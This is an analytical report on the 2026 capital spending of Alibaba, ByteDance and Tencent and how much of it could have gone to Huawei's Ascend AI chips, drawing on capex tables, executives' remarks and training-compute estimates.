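Much of this competition was for the 950DT, which leaves the 950PR somewhat easier to get. The two differ only in memory, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would, if anything, free silicon for more 950PRs. If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together received half of the planned 750,000, their 375,000 cards would cover the lowest reading of the orders reported in April, about 200,000, but not the 570,000 or more 950PRs that ByteDance alone could have bought with its whole reported budget.

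## What do their budgets show about their plans for computing?

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent or planned to spend far more on data centres and equipment in 2026 than in 2025. Huawei could have received only a small part of this money, so the totals are a poor guide to its sales. The companies' managers gave more useful information, especially about which work they expected Chinese chips to do.

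### What each company spent

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The figures in the table come from financial results for Tencent and Alibaba, and from press reports for ByteDance.

| Company | Period | Capex (RMB billion) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | January to March 2026 | 31.9 | Up 16% on a year earlier |
| Tencent | April to June 2026 | 52.8 | Up 176% |
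| Tencent | July to September 2026 | 81.4 | Up 527% |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 67.7 | Up 75% |
| Alibaba | July to September 2026 | 50.5 | Up 60% |
| ByteDance | All of 2026, as planned in May | More than 200 | At least 25% above its first plan |
| ByteDance | All of 2026, as discussed in September | Up to about 470 | More than double 2025 |

Tencent's spending rose fastest and strained its cash. Its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investments, fell from RMB56.7 billion in the first quarter (Zhang, 2026, *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*) to minus RMB13.8 billion in the second (Telecompaper, 2026, *Tencent records negative free cash in Q2 after surge in AI capex*).

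Alibaba spent RMB118 billion in two quarters, nearly a third of the RMB380 billion minimum it had set for three years of spending on AI and cloud infrastructure. In August it raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares, reportedly all for AI.

ByteDance's figures are the least certain. In May, two people told the South China Morning Post that the company had raised its 2026 budget from RMB160 billion to more than RMB200 billion (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). By September it was discussing up to $70 billion, or about RMB470 billion, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to press reports cited by 丁 (2026, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*). ByteDance could probably find the money, since it had nearly completed a $29.6 billion loan after first seeking $20 billion. The two budgets may cover different things, because Feng describes the RMB160 billion as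 AI spending and 丁 describes the $70 billion as total capex.

### How much of this could have gone to Huawei?

Tencent's three quarters, Alibaba's two and ByteDance's May budget add up to about RMB484 billion. Huawei expected about RMB83 billion from all its AI chip customers in 2026. Even if these three companies had bought every Ascend chip, the chips would have accounted for only 17% of the RMB484 billion. The real share must be well below that, because state-owned companies and others bought Ascend chips too, and the total leaves out one quarter for Tencent and two for Alibaba. Using ByteDance's larger budget instead lowers the maximum share to 11%.

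Tencent's capex for the third quarter alone exceeded RMB60 billion, the cost at September prices of all the 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in 2026. Tencent's sixfold increase is therefore poor evidence of huge Huawei orders.

Much of the money went on things other than AI chips. Tencent's capex covers computing equipment, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Alibaba attributed its capex increase in the June quarter partly to CPUs. It expected customers to use more AI agents, which need AI chips but also use CPUs for tasks such as searching files and running programs.

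Higher prices also raised the totals. Alibaba blamed the cost of chip components in both quarters, and one of Feng's sources gave memory prices as a reason for ByteDance's larger budget. If memory made up a quarter of a RMB160 billion budget and its price doubled, the same equipment would cost RMB200 billion, so ByteDance's entire increase by May could, in principle, have bought no extra computing. Huawei's chips also became more expensive. RMB40 billion would have bought about 670,000 950PRs at the start of the year, but only 500,000 in September.

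The timing of deliveries makes single quarters hard to interpret. Alibaba's capex fell by about 25% between the June and September quarters, just as T-Head was increasing production. 王 points out that chips arrive and enter the accounts in batches, so the fall doesn't show that Alibaba had lost interest in AI. T-Head may also distort the comparison, because Alibaba can get its chips at cost and so could add computing power while its capex stayed the same or fell.

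### Money recorded and money paid

Tencent publishes two capex figures, the amount it recorded and the amount it paid, and they can differ by billions of yuan. In the third quarter it recorded RMB81.4 billion and paid RMB65.1 billion, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). In the first quarter it recorded RMB31.9 billion and paid RMB37 billion. 王 compares Alibaba's capex with the RMB65.1 billion Tencent paid, which makes Tencent's lead look about half as large as it does with the RMB81.4 billion it recorded.

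Payments and recorded capex differ because a company may pay for equipment long before it arrives, or some time afterwards. If Tencent pays a deposit in March for servers that arrive in August, it normally records the servers as capex in August. Payments are therefore a better guide to what a company has reserved, while recorded capex better reflects what it has received.

Tencent made unusually large advance payments in the second and third quarters, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). At least RMB16 billion of the equipment it recorded in the third quarter must therefore have been either paid for earlier or still unpaid. *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* (韦, 2026) links the pressure on Tencent's cash in that quarter to advance payments for computing.

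Some of those payments may have been for chips that Tencent reportedly leased from Oracle. Oracle still owns those chips, so they may never appear in Tencent's capex. A company that switched from renting Nvidia chips to buying Huawei's could therefore report a large rise in capex without adding any computing power.

### ByteDance's Ascend plan as a share of its budget

ByteDance is the only one of the three with a reported budget for Huawei chips, which allows an estimate of their share of its total spending. The table compares the RMB40 billion it reportedly planned to spend on Ascend chips with each version of its total budget. The last column shows how much ByteDance would spend on the chips if they kept their original share of the budget.

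| Total budget for 2026 | Share represented by RMB40 billion | Ascend spending at a constant 25% |
|---|---|---|
| RMB160 billion, late 2025 | 25% | RMB40 billion |
| RMB200 billion, May 2026 | 20% | RMB50 billion |
| RMB470 billion, September 2026 | 9% | RMB118 billion |

The first row is the fairest comparison because both plans date from late 2025. In that row, Huawei's chips account for a quarter of ByteDance's planned capex, which is a lot for one supplier's chips. If about half of the budget was for AI chips and the rest for buildings, memory, networks and other equipment, Huawei would have received half of the chip money.

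But ByteDance can't have kept that share if its budget really grew to RMB470 billion. It would have had to buy RMB118 billion of Ascend chips, far more than Huawei expected to sell to all its customers. Most of any late increase must have gone elsewhere, whether to Nvidia computing abroad, other Chinese chips, memory or buildings.

The 25% also assumes that ByteDance could spend the whole RMB40 billion. If Huawei filled only 30% of the order, as it reportedly did with the older 910B, Huawei's share of the May budget would be 6%.

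Feng reports that ByteDance also allocated a bigger share of its larger budget to Chinese AI chips. This is better evidence of a change in plans than the larger total, because rising prices and new buildings wouldn't by themselves move money from foreign chips to Chinese ones. But Feng gives no percentage, and the money could have gone to Cambricon or Iluvatar as well as Huawei. Feng attributes the shift to political risk and Beijing's wish for companies to use Chinese semiconductors, neither of which implies that ByteDance thought the Chinese chips were better.

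### What Tencent told investors

KrASIA (2026) reports that in May, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told investors to expect much higher capex in the second half "as more China-designed ASICs become available to us month by month". This is the clearest link any of the three companies made between its total spending and the supply of Chinese chips, and it suggests that Tencent had the money and was waiting for the chips.

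Mitchell also said the shortage had left Tencent with few chips to rent out, because it had given its own products priority over its cloud customers. Mitchell expected to offer customers more as Chinese supply grew. In the third quarter, Tencent assigned more computing to renting out chips and selling access to models, and its cloud revenue grew faster as a result. This is fairly good evidence that more chips had arrived, although Tencent did not name their makers.

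But Chinese chips can't account for the whole rise. Tencent's capex grew by RMB21 billion between the first and second quarters, before the period when Mitchell expected most of the chips. Its known purchases from Enflame came to at most RMB2.5 billion in nine months, or 1.5% of its capex in that time.

By November the US government had restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad, and Tencent's managers distinguished between training and inference. Its president, Martin Lau, said that companies would have fewer advanced chips and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release, but that Chinese suppliers could fully support inference because the models had become so efficient. Mitchell cited Hy4 flash, a cheaper version of Tencent's latest model, which already ran efficiently on Chinese chips. Those chips were producing far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier.

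Lau's claim depends partly on Tencent's choice of models. The new assistant in Weixin uses a specialised model that is very cheap to run. Managers said offering it to all 1.4 billion users would cost less per quarter than Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot did earlier in the year. A company that designs small models for common tasks can do a lot with less powerful chips, but its cloud customers may want to run much larger models.

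Lau's claim is also in tension with Tencent's purchases. A month earlier, Tencent had reportedly joined Alibaba and ByteDance in ordering more than three million Nvidia cards, mainly for inference. Most likely, Chinese chips could run Tencent's models well enough, but Tencent couldn't get as many as it wanted. Lau was also speaking two days after Washington announced the new rule, when investors needed reassurance.

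Mitchell expected Tencent's quarterly cash payments to stay near their peak through 2027 and then fall. The fuller Chinese account shows that Mitchell meant cash paid, although Yicai's headline refers to capex. If the payments stayed at about RMB65 billion a quarter, Tencent would pay RMB260 billion in 2027. Lau expected similar equipment to be much cheaper in 2028, so Tencent's willingness to pay the higher prices suggests that it urgently needed more computing.

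Tencent was reportedly considering moving about RMB15 billion of spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. That is about 6% of the projected RMB260 billion total, so a change that mattered greatly to Huawei might not show up in Tencent's accounts.

### What Alibaba told investors

Eddie Wu was also optimistic about Chinese chips in November, but mainly about Alibaba's own. He said Chinese computing was developing faster than the company had expected, Yicai Global reports. Alibaba planned to buy other Chinese chips to cover part of its own inference, according to *阿里巴巴CEO吴泳铭：公司绝大部分新增AI芯片供给将以自研平头哥国产芯片为主* (陈, 2026).

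Wu expected the growth of T-Head's supply in 2027 and 2028 to make the pace of model development "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). A developer that doesn't know whether it will have 10,000 or 50,000 chips next year can hardly plan its next model, so it has a reason to prefer a chip with dependable supply, even if that chip is slower.

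Accounts of the same call differ on when Alibaba's spending would peak. Yicai Global reports that the company was moving past its heaviest investment, while 饶 reports that the heaviest spending would come in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The second account fits better with Wu's forecast that Alibaba's cash flow would not turn positive until the second half of 2028. It would also mean that most of the spending was still to come, at a time when Alibaba expected T-Head to supply most of its new AI chips.

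ByteDance holds no such calls with public investors. The nearest equivalent is Feng's report of a larger share for Chinese chips, but Feng relies on unnamed sources and does not explain how ByteDance meant to use the chips.

### Do they train on Nvidia's chips and run models on Chinese ones?

Chinese developers usually train on foreign chips and run inference on Chinese ones, a practice 王 calls 外训内推 (roughly "train outside, infer inside"). This plan made sense for 2026 because the companies could train abroad and Huawei's 950PR suited part of their inference in China.

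Tencent fits the pattern best. It reportedly leased Oracle's chips to train its next models, and its managers expected the loss of advanced chips to delay training but not inference. Beijing's conditions for importing H200s pushed companies in the same direction.

Alibaba was breaking the pattern by training its next Qwen models on T-Head chips, but it is hard to judge how far. "Training" could mean building the largest model from scratch, building smaller Qwen models, or only the later stages of training an existing model to follow instructions. Alibaba had not yet released the models, so outsiders could not compare them with models trained on Nvidia's chips.

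ByteDance's Seed-OSS models are a second exception. ByteDance said specifically that it had pre-trained them on Chinese chips, which is a stronger claim than saying only that it had trained them on those chips. But it was planning larger runs, so these were probably not its largest models.

Neither company is known to have used Huawei's chips for this work. These cases weaken the idea that Chinese chips are only good for inference, but they don't show that either company relied on Ascend chips for its main models.

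The companies also wanted Nvidia chips for inference, which is another exception to the pattern. These included the workstation cards they ordered in October and probably some of the chips for ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

### What it would take to train on Huawei's chips

A rough calculation shows why a shortage of Nvidia chips delays a model without making it impossible. Training takes about six calculations for each parameter in use and each token of text, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model. Inference takes only the first two. If a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, the total is:

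6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations

An H200 can do 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. The 950DT should reach about 486 trillion, like the 950PR. If engineers get half of the rated speed from the H200 and, with Huawei's software, a third from the 950DT, 10,000 H200s would finish the same job in about 21 days and 10,000 950DTs in about 64.

Real projects take much longer on either chip, because developers also run many experiments and have to restart after failures. If the experiments and restarts also took three times as long, a company that releases a model every six months could fall far behind.

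Tencent could make up the difference by using 30,000 950DTs, which would cost RMB7.5 billion at September prices. That is less than a tenth of its capex for the third quarter, so it could afford them. Getting them would be harder, because 30,000 chips would be nearly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026, and DeepSeek alone wanted at least 160,000. Tencent's engineers would also have to keep three times as many chips working together, with software they had used far less than Nvidia's.
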